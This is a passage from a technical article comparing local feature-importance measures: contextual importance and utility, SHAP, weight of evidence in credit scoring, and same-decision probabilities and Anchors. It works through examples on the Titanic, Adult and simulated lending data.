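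| Dataset | Feature | Permutation | Contextual importance | Mean absolute Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | Gender | 24.4 ± 0.3 | 23.6 ± 0.5 | 47.9 ± 1.3 |
| Titanic | Class | 16.3 ± 0.2 | 25.4 ± 0.4 | 18.5 ± 1.3 |
| Titanic | Age | 15.7 ± 0.2 | 22.7 ± 0.3 | 14.2 ± 1.0 |
| Adult | Marital status | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 10.4 ± 0.2 | 22.7 ± 0.7 |
| Adult | Capital gain | 9.9 ± 0.0 | 29.9 ± 0.7 | 14.0 ± 1.2 |
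| Adult | Capital loss | 8.2 ± 0.0 | 17.2 ± 0.2 | 5.0 ± 0.5 |

Contextual importance varied less between runs than the Shapley values did, and it was faster to compute (3,314 seconds against 25,111 for Adult). But much of the Shapley values' spread and computing time comes from the software Främling chose, which estimates them by random sampling. Both models consist of decision trees, for which TreeSHAP needs no such sampling. Contextual importance is stable because CIU's samples always include the smallest and largest values of a numerical feature. If the output only rises or only falls with that feature, every run gives the same range.

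The figure for capital gain is probably large because a big capital gain, though rare, can push the predicted probability of a high income close to 1, and importance includes that possibility for everyone, even people who have no investments. Främling finds the high Shapley figure for marital status hard to explain. It is probably high because marital status differs between many people in the data and so often moves a prediction away from the average.

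Främling also explained the prediction for one Titanic passenger, an 8-year-old boy in first class with a survival probability of 63.6 per cent:

| Feature | Importance | Utility | Contextual influence | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.334 | 0 | −0.334 | −0.070 | −0.419 |
| Age | 0.637 | 0.899 | +0.508 | +0.749 | +0.203 |
| Class | 0.212 | 0.698 | +0.084 | +0.116 | +0.030 |

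The importances are easy to read. Changing only the boy's age could move his predicted chance of survival by 64 percentage points, and his actual age is close to the most favourable one.

The last three columns need more caution. Främling concludes that the Shapley values over-emphasise age, but the published values for all seven features add up to 0.754, which is more than local accuracy allows for a prediction of 0.636, so they must be rescaled or wrong.

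The contextual influences are twice what the paper's formula gives. With a reference of 0.5, the formula limits them to between −0.5 and 0.5, but age has an influence of 0.508. The 2022 definition includes a scaling factor, which Främling set to 2. The 2023 tables for real data appear to keep this factor, while the table for an artificial nonlinear function does not. A reader who relied on the fixed range would misjudge the doubled values by a factor of two.

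Another problem is that the text and table disagree on the single-person results for Adult. The text describes capital gain as the person's most important feature, with one of the best possible values. In the table, marital status has the highest importance (0.520), while capital gain has an importance of 0.241 and a utility of only 0.218. The text and table may describe different people.

In their earlier comparison, Främling and colleagues found that contextual influence and Shapley values largely agreed on a flower dataset and on Boston house prices but differed for the boy in the Titanic dataset. They questioned the Shapley result because nearly all the values were positive, although the survival probability was only 0.61. That objection assumes a reference of 0.5, but the average survival probability in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* is 0.404, so one would expect mostly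 positive values.

### Are the values comparable between models?

Främling and colleagues describe importance and utility as absolute values and influence as relative. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* argues that a known range lets a reader judge whether a value is high without seeing the other features.

Both measures are unit-free, provided the analyst rescales the full range along with the output. They are not order-invariant, as these importances show:

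| Output of the running example | Full range | x1 at (1,1) | x2 at (1,1) | x2 at (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 to 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Log-odds, temperature 2 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Log-odds, temperature 2 | 0 to 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Probability | 0 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Probability | 0.5 to 0.953 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Probability, temperature 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
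| Probability, 2 added to the log-odds | 0 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The Python package can describe importance values in words. In its Titanic example, 0.19 is "very low importance", 0.27 is "low" and 0.67 is "high". By those labels, x1 at (1,1) has high importance in log-odds and low or very low importance in probability.

When the full range is 0 to 1, the division changes nothing, so importance is a difference between two probabilities and is as sensitive to temperature and class weights as any other such difference. It still has a clear meaning. An importance of 0.22 in one model and 0.20 in another means that the feature can move the first model's probability by 22 percentage points and the second's by 20, whatever the baselines.

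Dividing by each model's own log-odds range removes differences in temperature, but it also removes real differences in strength. A model with log-odds 0.2·x1 + 0.1·x2 also has importances of 0.67 and 0.33, although its probabilities range only from 0.500 to 0.574.

Utility also depends on the output scale unless the feature has its best or worst value. If a feature can move the log-odds anywhere from 0 to 4 and they are currently 1.5, its utility is 0.38 in log-odds but 0.66 in probability. With a reference of 0.5, the feature's influence is therefore negative in log-odds and positive in probability.

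### Where does the full range come from?

CIU normally uses an output range of 0 to 1 for probabilities. For a regression model, *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model* (Främling, 2020) suggests using the smallest and largest outputs in the training data, such as 5,000 and 50,000 dollars for prices in the Boston data.

Such a range can depend on a single record. In the house-price model used earlier, suppose houses have 50 to 200 square metres and one to three bathrooms, in every combination. Prices then run from 215,000 to 545,000 dollars, and the importances are 0.91 for floor area and 0.09 for bathrooms. Adding one mansion with 500 square metres and three bathrooms raises the top price to 1,145,000 dollars and lowers the importance of bathrooms to 0.03 for every house, although the model has not changed.

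Importance can also exceed 1 when the range is taken from the training data. Främling's proof that importance lies between 0 and 1 assumes that the full range covers every output reachable by changing one feature. If the small houses in the training data had three bathrooms and the large ones had one, the observed prices would run only from 245,000 to 515,000 dollars. Varying the floor area alone changes the price by 300,000 dollars, so its importance would be 1.11.

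Log-odds have no natural limits, since probabilities of 0 and 1 correspond to infinite log-odds. Dividing by an infinite range would make every importance zero. The range of 0 to 3 in the running example is specific to that model.

Even for probabilities, definitions of importance differ in the range they divide by. Patil and Främling define the joint importance of all the features as 1, which implies dividing by the range the model can reach. In the 2020 paper's flower example, Främling divided by the full range of 0 to 1, so varying all the features together gave an importance of only 0.87 to 0.93. In the running example, the importance of x1 at (1,1) is 0.22 with the full range and 0.49 with the reachable range.

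The theory also does not fix the output scale. Främling allows any function that converts outputs into utilities between 0 and 1, but in the 2022 paper he works out only straight-line functions and leaves the rest, including the logistic function, out of scope. Applying the logistic function to log-odds gives the probability version of CIU, while a straight line gives the log-odds version, so choosing a utility function means choosing an output scale.

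### Ranges based on unrealistic inputs

The software finds the lowest and highest outputs by trying every category of a categorical feature, and the extremes of a numerical one plus random values between them. Some of the resulting records are impossible. In the Titanic data, "class" can be "deck crew", so the calculation for the 8-year-old boy includes an 8-year-old member of the deck crew.

Främling replies that many models, including most tree ensembles, do not produce outputs outside the permitted range even for strange inputs. For other models, an analyst could discard samples too far from the training data. Främling adds that an importance above 1 can serve as a warning that the model is unstable, and that KernelSHAP and LIME also create unrealistic records.

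The first reply shows only that the measure stays within its limits. A random forest will return a probability between 0 and 1 for the child sailor, but no data support that probability, and it may still set one end of the reachable range. The comparison with SHAP is partly fair, but SHAP averages over many records, while a single odd output can determine a minimum or a maximum. Discarding distant samples would address the problem directly, but it would also require choosing a distance cutoff. The 2023 and 2024 papers leave this approach to future research.

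### Evidence from other researchers

Most of the direct comparisons come from Främling and collaborators. Canha's master's thesis (2022), *Building a Benchmark Framework for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, which Främling supervised, compared nine methods on heart disease data and found that CIU covered ten desirable properties better than the others. *A Functionally Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (Canha, Kubler and colleagues, 2025), which Främling co-authored, demonstrated the framework on LIME and SHAP only.

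*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey by other researchers, describes CIU explanations as bounded, faithful and easier to interpret, but it relies on earlier studies for this claim. *Black Box Model Explanations and the Human Interpretability Expectations* (2022), an outside application of CIU to homicide prediction, used only importance because importance and utility had ranked the features identically in preliminary tests. This raises a question about how users compute the measures, since the two rankings do not match in general. At (0,1) in the running example, x1 and x2 have nearly equal importances, but their utilities are 0 and 1.

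A fair comparison would also need a criterion that doesn't favour one definition. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* considers LIME and SHAP explanations not directly comparable because the two methods define an important feature differently. CIU adds a third definition. Testing whether an explanation matches the reachable range of outputs will favour CIU, while testing whether attributions add up to the prediction's difference from the average will favour SHAP.

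## Can local importance be stated as evidence?

SHAP, LIME and CIU measure how a model's output depends on a feature. Weight of evidence instead measures how strongly an observation supports an outcome, such as a default, in a given population. Its true value does not depend on any model, so an estimate of it can be right or wrong.

### The log of a likelihood ratio

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, surveys an idea that Alan Turing used for codebreaking in the Second World War. The weight of evidence that an observation E provides for a hypothesis H is

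W(H : E) = log [ P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ]

A loaded die that shows a six a third of the time is twice as likely to roll a six as a fair die, so a six provides log 2 = 0.69 units of evidence that the die is loaded. A roll other than a six has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, so it provides log 0.8 = −0.22 units.

Weight of evidence equals a change in log-odds. By Bayes' rule,

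P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) · P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(E) and leaves

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Taking logs gives what Good calls the basic property: "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

Suppose the four probabilities in the running example are the true probabilities of default. Then 59.8 per cent of the people who default have x1 = 1, compared with 17.8 per cent of those who don't. The log of the ratio of these percentages is 1.21. Learning that x1 = 1 raises the probability of default from 0.766 to 0.917, which increases the log-odds by the same amount, from 1.19 to 2.40.

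Turing measured evidence in bans, which use base-10 logs, and decibans, which are tenths of a ban. In decibans, 1.21 becomes 5.3. Good shows that this formula is the only one possible, apart from the choice of unit, if evidence depends only on the two probabilities of the observation and pieces of evidence add up.

The sum has to allow for overlap, however. In *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003), the rule for two observations is

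W(H : E1 and E2) = W(H : E1) + W(H : E2, given E1)

Counting the same observation a second time therefore adds nothing. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) extends the rule to any number of observations, each weighed given the ones before it.

### Three scales for one classification

In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed explaining a classification by comparing two probabilities. The first, p, is the model's probability for a class. The second, q, is the probability when one feature's value is unknown, which they approximate by averaging the model's probabilities over that feature's possible values. They offered three scales for the comparison:

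- probability difference: p − q
- information difference: log p − log q
- weight of evidence: log-odds of p − log-odds of q

At (1,1) in the running example, p is 0.953, and q is 0.842 without x1 and 0.917 without x2. In natural logs, the three scales give:

| Scale | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | +0.111 | +0.036 |
| Information difference for "default" | +0.124 | +0.038 |
| Information difference for "no default" | −1.205 | −0.563 |
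| Weight of evidence for "default" | +1.328 | +0.602 |

The information difference depends heavily on which class one explains. Learning x1 raises the probability of default by only 13%, from 0.842 to 0.953, but cuts the probability of no default by 70%, from 0.158 to 0.047. Weight of evidence is the information difference for "default" minus the one for "no default", so swapping the classes only reverses its sign.

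Good rejects the other two scales as measures of evidence. Adding 0.25 to a probability can take it from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 0.75 to certainty, but from 0.9 it would give an impossible 1.15. He says a similar objection applies to the ratio of the two probabilities and to the log of that ratio, which is the information difference. The argument is convincing for evidence, but a bank estimating its losses still needs the difference in probability.

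Weights of evidence are also easy to interpret. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), which uses them to explain classifiers, gives the example of a cough that doubles the odds of flu and so has a weight of log 2.

### Evidence given the rest of the record

Lenders have long used tables of weights of evidence in credit scoring, with one value for each category of a feature. In such a table, a credit card balance at 85 per cent of its limit has the same value whether the borrower has a fifteen-year record with no missed payments or a two-year record with several recent ones.

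Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measure what a feature adds for one applicant once the lender knows everything else:

conditional evidence of feature i = log-odds of default given the whole record − log-odds given the record without feature i

Suppose 10 per cent of applicants with the same remaining record default, and the applicant's card information raises this probability to 20 per cent. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the card information supplies log 2.25 = 0.81 units of evidence. The 10 per cent is an average over the card balances and limits that such applicants have, not the default rate at a balance of zero.

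The grouping of the columns matters because the share of a card limit in use is the balance divided by the limit and adds no evidence once both are known. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the balance, the limit and the share in use as one block.

The features' conditional evidence does not generally add up to the total evidence. Suppose 10 per cent of all applicants default, compared with 40 per cent of those with a serious missed payment, and the missed-payment column appears twice in the record. A missed payment provides 1.79 units of evidence, but removing either copy loses nothing, so each copy's conditional evidence is zero.

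Interacting features can cause the opposite problem. If two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the probability of default is 40 per cent when they differ and 10 per cent when they match, knowing only one of them leaves the probability at its average of 25 per cent. For an applicant whose features differ, removing either one lowers the probability from 40 to 25 per cent, so each has a conditional evidence of 0.69, and their sum of 1.39 is twice the total.

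Sudjianto and Burakov restore additivity with the Shapley formula, using

V(S) = log-odds of default given the features in S − log-odds of default when no feature is known

Each step in the formula is then the evidence a feature adds when the features before it are already known, and the features' averages over all orders sum to the total. The duplicate columns get 0.90 each and the interacting features get 0.35 each.

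For the running example at (1,1), the total evidence is 3 − 1.19 = 1.81:

| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the feature alone | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Conditional evidence | 1.33 | 0.60 | 1.93 |
| Shapley evidence | 1.27 | 0.54 | 1.81 |
| Ordinary log-odds SHAP | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

### Averaging probabilities before taking log-odds

Shapley evidence and ordinary SHAP are both in log-odds here, but ordinary SHAP averages the log-odds directly. Shapley evidence uses the probability of default given the known features, so it averages probabilities first and then converts the result to log-odds.

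Sudjianto and Burakov illustrate the difference between averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities with a case whose log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average log-odds are 2, but the average probability is 0.741, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

In the earlier example of a sign reversal, which used the same two values, an instance with log-odds of 1.6 had a SHAP value of −0.4 in log-odds. Its evidence is 1.6 − 1.05 = +0.55, which in this case has the same sign as its SHAP value in probability.

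Sudjianto and Burakov prove that a model's Shapley values equal Shapley evidence if three conditions hold: the model gives the true probabilities, the calculation averages probabilities before converting them to log-odds, and the values of absent features come from records that match on the known features. The "logit" option of SHAP's KernelExplainer satisfies the second condition, which is why it gave the same 1.27 and 0.54 for the running example. The option does not satisfy the third condition when features are correlated.

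The weighted naive Bayes classifier shows another difference between the two measures. According to *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, a feature's log-odds Shapley value in this model is a fitted weight times the difference between the feature's weight of evidence and the population average of that evidence. Suppose the fitted weight is 1, 10 per cent of people default, and a warning sign appears in 40 per cent of defaulters and 10 per cent of the others. Having the sign provides 1.39 units of evidence and lacking it provides −0.41. The population average is −0.17, so the Shapley values are 1.56 and −0.23. A feature value provides zero evidence when it is equally common in both outcomes, but its Shapley value is zero when its evidence equals the population average. The two measures can therefore have opposite signs when the evidence lies between zero and that average.

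### How accurately can one estimate evidence?

Nobody knows the true probabilities in real data, so Sudjianto and Burakov first tested their estimates on simulated credit records. A formula set each applicant's probability of default, which let them compute the true evidence numerically. They ran the simulation five times, with 300,000 records each time.

They compared two main estimators, both based on boosted trees:

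- The direct estimator fits one model to the whole record and another without the feature, recalibrates both, and subtracts their log-odds.
- The projection estimator fits only the first model to the outcomes. It then trains a second model to predict the first one's probabilities from the remaining features, and subtracts the log-odds.

The table gives the root-mean-square error of each estimator beside the standard deviation of the true conditional evidence.

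| Block of features | Spread of true evidence | Direct error | Projection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balance and limit | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Missed payments | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Age of credit record | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Recent credit applications | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Instalment debt | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Public record | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Projection had the smaller error for every block. Its second model is trained on probabilities instead of noisy yes/no outcomes. The second model also tends to repeat the first model's errors, which then partly cancel in the subtraction. This advantage might not hold if the first model is poor, a case the simulation did not test.

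Assigning zero evidence to everyone would have given an error of about 0.10 for instalment debt, so projection was barely better and the direct estimator was worse. Errors were also larger for rejected applicants, who are the most likely to ask for an explanation. For missed payments, the projection error rose from 0.18 to 0.26.

Conditional evidence recovered a pattern that ordinary tables missed. Sudjianto and Burakov built the simulation so that a short credit history lowered the risk of applicants who used much of their card limit. Among applicants using more than half their limit, the true evidence from the length of credit history averaged −0.45 for histories under four years and +0.25 for longer ones. Projection gave −0.41 and +0.23, while the table values averaged +0.08 and 0.00. This tests whether the method can find a reversal, but not whether such a reversal exists among real borrowers.

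The conditional values also often failed to add up to the total evidence. For rejected applicants, their sum averaged between 0.74 and 0.88 across the five runs, while total evidence averaged between 1.39 and 1.58. The Shapley version divides the total exactly, and its projection estimates had errors of 0.05 to 0.18.

The same pattern appears in information value, which lenders use to summarise a feature over a population. Information value is the average evidence among defaulters minus the average among non-defaulters. It was 2.51 for the whole record. The values for the blocks added up to 4.56 when each block was measured alone, because the blocks shared information, and to 1.43 when each was measured last, with all the others already known. Instalment debt had a value of 0.68 when measured alone, 0.01 when measured last, and 0.24 in the Shapley division.

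Sudjianto and Burakov also applied the method to 9,443 real records of home-equity credit lines from the scoring company FICO. They could not calculate errors on these data, so they compared the estimators with each other. Direct and projection estimates correlated at 0.87 for card debt and 0.84 for missed payments, but at only 0.50 for the number and mix of accounts and 0.35 for instalment debt. Even the high correlations are weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because both estimators use the same full model and its errors would affect both.

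### Evidence in the data and use by the model

A feature can provide evidence about an outcome without affecting the model or the outcome. When Sudjianto and Burakov removed instalment debt from their simulation's risk formula, its conditional evidence fell to exactly zero, but its average Shapley evidence for rejected applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116. Instalment debt still indicated financial stress, which the simulation also linked to missed payments and high card balances. A large Shapley evidence value therefore does not show that a model uses the feature or that changing it would reduce the risk.

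Whether local importance can be stated as evidence is related to how SHAP fills in absent features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls SHAP values interventional if they ignore correlations between features and observational if they account for them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about which to prefer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that these depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic records. Someone stating local importance as evidence needs observational values, while someone debugging a model needs interventional ones.

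Even observational SHAP values describe the fitted model unless the analyst defines them otherwise. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) distinguishes SHAP values for a fitted model from SHAP values for the unknown average outcome in the population. Evidence applies to the second kind, which can only be estimated.

A lender that has to tell applicants why it rejected them needs to explain the score. Sudjianto and Burakov do this by comparing each rejected applicant's score with those of applicants who narrowly passed, and they say conditional evidence is not a substitute for such an explanation. One simulated applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53 per cent of a card limit. When this applicant was compared with a broad group who narrowly passed, missed payments contributed 1.87 to the gap in log-odds and card use contributed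 −0.07. When the comparison was with applicants who narrowly passed and had more similar records, the contributions were 0.61 and 1.14.

The true Shapley evidence was 1.96 for missed payments and 0.71 for card use, whichever comparison group the lender chose. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant as an extreme case, but changing the group changed the leading block for 32 per cent of the rejected applicants.

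Evidence can also be about the explanation itself. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) run LIME or SHAP repeatedly on one prediction and weigh the evidence for a hypothesis such as "features 1 and 2 are relevant". They give a two-feature hypothesis a prior probability of 1/4, which is odds of 1/3. If 90 of 100 runs select that pair, the odds become 9 and the evidence is log(9 ÷ 1/3) = 3.30.

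Conti and colleagues prove that when the hypothesis comes from the explainer's own average result, the evidence goes to infinity as the random variation disappears. An explainer that always returned the same wrong pair would therefore get a perfect score. The score also compares two different events, because the prior covers any set that includes the pair, while the count includes only that exact pair. Neither problem affects Sudjianto and Burakov's method, whose evidence is about defaults.

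### Are the values comparable between models?

If two models of the same outcome use the same features and both give the true probabilities, they are the same function, so their ordinary SHAP values would also agree if the analyst computed them in the same way. The advantage of evidence is that when two models give different values for it, at least one model must be wrong, whereas differing SHAP values can both be correct descriptions of different models.

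The next table shows the Shapley evidence one would calculate at (1,1) after various changes to the running example.

| Change | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 | 0.54 |
| Log-odds divided by 2 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Log-odds divided by 2, then recalibrated to the outcomes | 1.27 | 0.54 |
| 2 added to the log-odds, same background data | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 added to the log-odds, background data reweighted in the same way | 1.27 | 0.54 |
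| x1 = 1 in 90 per cent of the population | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| x1 left out of the model | – | 0.49 |

Dividing the log-odds by 2 makes the model underconfident, and the calculation then understates the evidence by more than half. Recalibrating the model corrects this error. Perfect recalibration would undo any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, so the evidence calculated afterwards would be the same with or without the transformation. Isotonic regression comes close to this in practice because it uses only the order of the scores. Platt scaling, which Sudjianto and Burakov used, can undo only a shift or rescaling of the log-odds.

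Evidence also does not depend on how common the outcome is, as long as the features have the same distribution within each outcome. Half of the people in the FICO data had defaulted, far more than in an ordinary loan portfolio, but this oversampling does not change the true evidence. The fourth row of the table shows the mistake of giving defaulters extra weight in training but not in the background data, which makes the probabilities and the averages describe different populations.

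Calibration can be tested directly. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) requires a model's log-ratio to equal the weight of evidence that the log-ratio itself provides. For example, if a model assigns some applicants a total log-ratio of 2, that value must be about 7.4 (e²) times as common among defaulters as among non-defaulters.

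Passing this test does not make every individual value accurate. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the full model was well calibrated overall, but its log-odds for individual applicants had a typical error of 0.20 to 0.23. They repeated the direct estimates with two other boosting libraries, and errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.21 across the three libraries and six blocks. A difference of 0.2 between two models may therefore be only estimation error.

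The last two rows of the table show real differences in evidence, the first from a change in population and the second from omitting a predictor. Omitting a predictor affects evidence as well as log-odds SHAP values, even when both models are perfectly calibrated.

Lenders face the population problem whenever they learn only from the loans they approved. In the simulation, an earlier approval policy accepted 69 per cent of applicants and screened out many with high card use and missed payments. Approved applicants had lower card use than applicants overall with otherwise similar records, so a high balance stood out more among them. For applicants the current model rejected, switching the reference population from all applicants to approved ones changed the true conditional evidence by an average of 0.54 for card use and 0.74 for missed payments. These changes are three to four times the average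 projection errors for those blocks.

A unit of evidence means the same thing mathematically for every outcome, but its practical importance varies. If missed payments add 0.5 units of evidence for default and blood pressure adds 0.5 units for a stroke, each multiplies the odds of its outcome by 1.65, but the change in probability depends on the starting risk. Whether the two features matter equally also depends on what else each record contains and how much harm each outcome does.

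## Can local importance be stated as the probability that a decision holds?

A lender may care less about an applicant's exact score than about how firmly each feature supports the decision. One way to measure this support is to fix some of the applicant's features, redraw the others from background data and count how often the decision stays the same. Another is to change one feature and count how often the decision changes. Both methods give probabilities and use the model's score only to determine whether the decision is yes or no.

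Suppose the running example predicts repayment, and a lender approves anyone whose predicted probability is at least 0.75. The lender approves (1,0) and (1,1), whose probabilities are 0.881 and 0.953, and rejects (0,0) and (0,1). For the applicant at (1,1), fixing x1 and redrawing x2 always leads to approval, while fixing x2 and redrawing x1 leads to approval half the time.

### Fixing features and redrawing the rest

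These two figures, 1 and 0.5, are same-decision probabilities. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, define this measure for any set S of features:

SDP(S) = P(a redrawn record gets the instance's decision | the features in S keep the instance's values)

They draw the other features from the data distribution, given the values of the fixed ones.

The lender approves half of all applicants, so the probability is 0.5 even when no features are fixed. The 0.5 for x2 is therefore not evidence that x2 matters. At a lender that approves 95 per cent of applicants, fixing an irrelevant feature would give 0.95. A feature's probability is informative only when compared with the probability when no features are fixed.

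Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, apply the same idea to rules. An anchor is a list of conditions, such as "x1 = 1", that nearly guarantees the model's decision. Two numbers describe a rule A:

- precision = P(a redrawn record gets the instance's decision | it satisfies A)
- coverage = P(a redrawn record satisfies A)

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) had already defined precision this way. The search for an anchor starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach a precision of 0.95 with enough statistical confidence. At (1,1), "x1 = 1" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. Adding "x2 = 1" would halve the coverage without raising the precision.

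Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether 26 students could predict a model's decisions on new records after seeing an explanation, with the option of answering "I don't know". After one explanation of an income model, students with anchors were right in 100 per cent of the cases they answered, compared with 68 per cent for students with LIME. However, they answered only 43 per cent of cases, compared with 89 per cent with LIME. After a second explanation, accuracy was 87 per cent with anchors and 90 per cent with LIME. Anchors did clearly better on two tasks about questions on images (93 and 99 per cent, against 58 and 76 with LIME). The task suited anchors because they state a decision, whereas LIME explanations give slopes.

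Anchors does not give each feature an importance score. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) derives one by taking 1 minus the share of records that meet the rule's condition on that feature. If half the records have x1 = 1, the rule "x1 = 1" gives x1 an importance of 0.5 and x2 an importance of 0. If 90 per cent of records had x1 = 1, the importance of x1 would fall to 0.1, although the decision would still depend on x1 alone.

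### Sufficiency and necessity

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, treat these methods as cases of two older ideas. For a factor such as "x1 = 1", they define:

- sufficiency = P(decision | factor present)
- necessity = P(factor present | decision)

Sufficiency is another name for the same-decision probability. Watson and colleagues show that when the explained output is a yes/no decision, SHAP averages the increases in this probability. Necessity is the share of approved applicants who have the factor.

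The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the same two words, sufficiency and necessity, for the effects of changing a factor. Causal sufficiency is the probability that introducing the factor would produce the decision, among cases with neither the factor nor the decision. Causal necessity is the probability that removing the factor would undo the decision, among cases with both. By the first definition, x2 has a necessity of 0.5, because half of the approved applicants have x2 = 1. If we treat the model as the causal system, the causal necessity of x2 is 0, because changing x2 never reverses an approval.

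### Why the output scale drops out

All these measures are order-invariant. Let f(z) be the score of a record z, t the threshold, and h any strictly increasing function. Then

f(z) ≥ t exactly when h(f(z)) ≥ h(t)

Every record therefore gets the same decision under the new score and threshold as under the old ones. The measures depend only on these decisions and on how the analyst redraws the records. If the redrawing does not use the score, h changes neither the decisions nor the redrawing, so every probability stays the same.

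Now divide the running example's log-odds by 2. The four probabilities become 0.500, 0.622, 0.731 and 0.818. A threshold that moves with the score falls to 0.634, and the lender approves the same applicants as before. If the threshold stays at 0.75, only (1,1) passes. Each cell gives the values for x1 and x2 at (1,1):

| Measure | Original, threshold 0.75 | Log-odds halved, threshold 0.634 | Log-odds halved, threshold 0.75 |
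|---|---|---|---|
| Same-decision probability | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Necessity | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Causal sufficiency | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Causal necessity | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The last column reflects a real change in decisions, since the lender now rejects (1,0) and an approval needs both features. The measures depend on the decision rule but not on the output scale.

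Some decision rules need no adjustment when a model's scores are transformed. A lender that approves the top half of its applicants would approve the same people after any increasing transformation of their scores. A probability threshold of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, which temperature scaling does not change. A classifier that picks the class with the highest logit makes the same choice when the same amount is added to every logit.

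Same-decision probabilities can be compared between an XGBoost model that outputs log-odds and a random forest that outputs probabilities, provided both use the same background data. The models' approval rates should also match, because otherwise the model that approves more cases will have higher same-decision probabilities for its approvals, regardless of what it has learned about the features.

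### The lost distance from the threshold

An applicant scored at 0.751 and one scored at 0.999 both count as approved. Wang and colleagues object that the difference between such scores is vital in many fields, since a doctor cares how likely cancer is, not only whether the prediction is yes or no.

The loss also makes the measures change abruptly with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.74, the causal necessity of x1 at (1,1) is 1, because changing x1 lowers the applicant's score to 0.731 and the applicant is rejected. At a threshold of 0.73, the applicant is still approved after the same change, so the necessity is 0.

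Watson and colleagues reply that explanations are always contrasts. They argue that a loan applicant is less interested in why her credit score is exactly what it is than in why it is below a cut-off such as 700. That is a good answer for someone facing a known cut-off, but it doesn't help the doctor.

They add that many yes/no questions together can approximate a continuous output. In the running example, when x1 = 1 is fixed, the score passes any threshold up to 0.881 with probability 1 and any threshold between there and 0.953 with probability 0.5. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this is 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.072 = 0.917, which equals the average probability that SHAP uses for the same set of features. But spacing the thresholds evenly in probability is a choice of output scale, and spacing them evenly in log-odds would give a different average. Recovering the distance this way therefore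 brings back the dependence on output scale that the single yes/no decision had removed.

Wang and colleagues choose to work with the average prediction instead, partly because it is easier to compute. It also gives a lower bound on the same-decision probability. Suppose a share p of the redrawn records pass the threshold T, and no record scores above U. The average is then at most p·U + (1 − p)·T, so

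p ≥ (average − T) / (U − T)

The bound depends on the output scale, although the quantity it bounds does not. With x1 fixed at (1,1), the true value is 1, but the bound is 0.82 in probability and 0.74 in log-odds.

The length of an anchor gives some indication of how close a prediction is to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a person whose predicted probability of a high income is only 0.57 and whose anchor needs nine conditions. A rule that long is a sign that the decision is fragile but offers little else, and they suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such a case.

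### How the features are redrawn

Suppose x1 and x2 are each still 1 in half of the records but now agree in 90 per cent of them. If the analyst fixes x2 = 1 and draws x1 from records where x2 is also 1, the lender approves with probability 0.9. If the analyst ignores the correlation and draws x1 from all records, the probability is 0.5. The first method makes x2 look almost sufficient for approval, although the decision never depends on it.

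For tables, Anchors draws all the unfixed features from one real record. This preserves their correlations with one another but not with the fixed features. For images, it pastes another picture over the parts that the rule leaves free. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that such images are unrealistic and that their image explanations "cannot be used for comparison" across images. They add that every method that alters inputs, as SHAP and LIME do, has this difficulty. Watson and colleagues require the user to specify the distribution, so two analysts can at least see why their answers differ.

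The random search also adds variation. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, found that Anchors returned an average of seven different rules when run repeatedly on the same record in a dataset on reoffending. They also added slight noise to each record 50 times. Across three datasets, Anchors produced about 7 to 14 different rules per record, while their own method, which derives rules from a random forest, produced 1.1 to 1.5.

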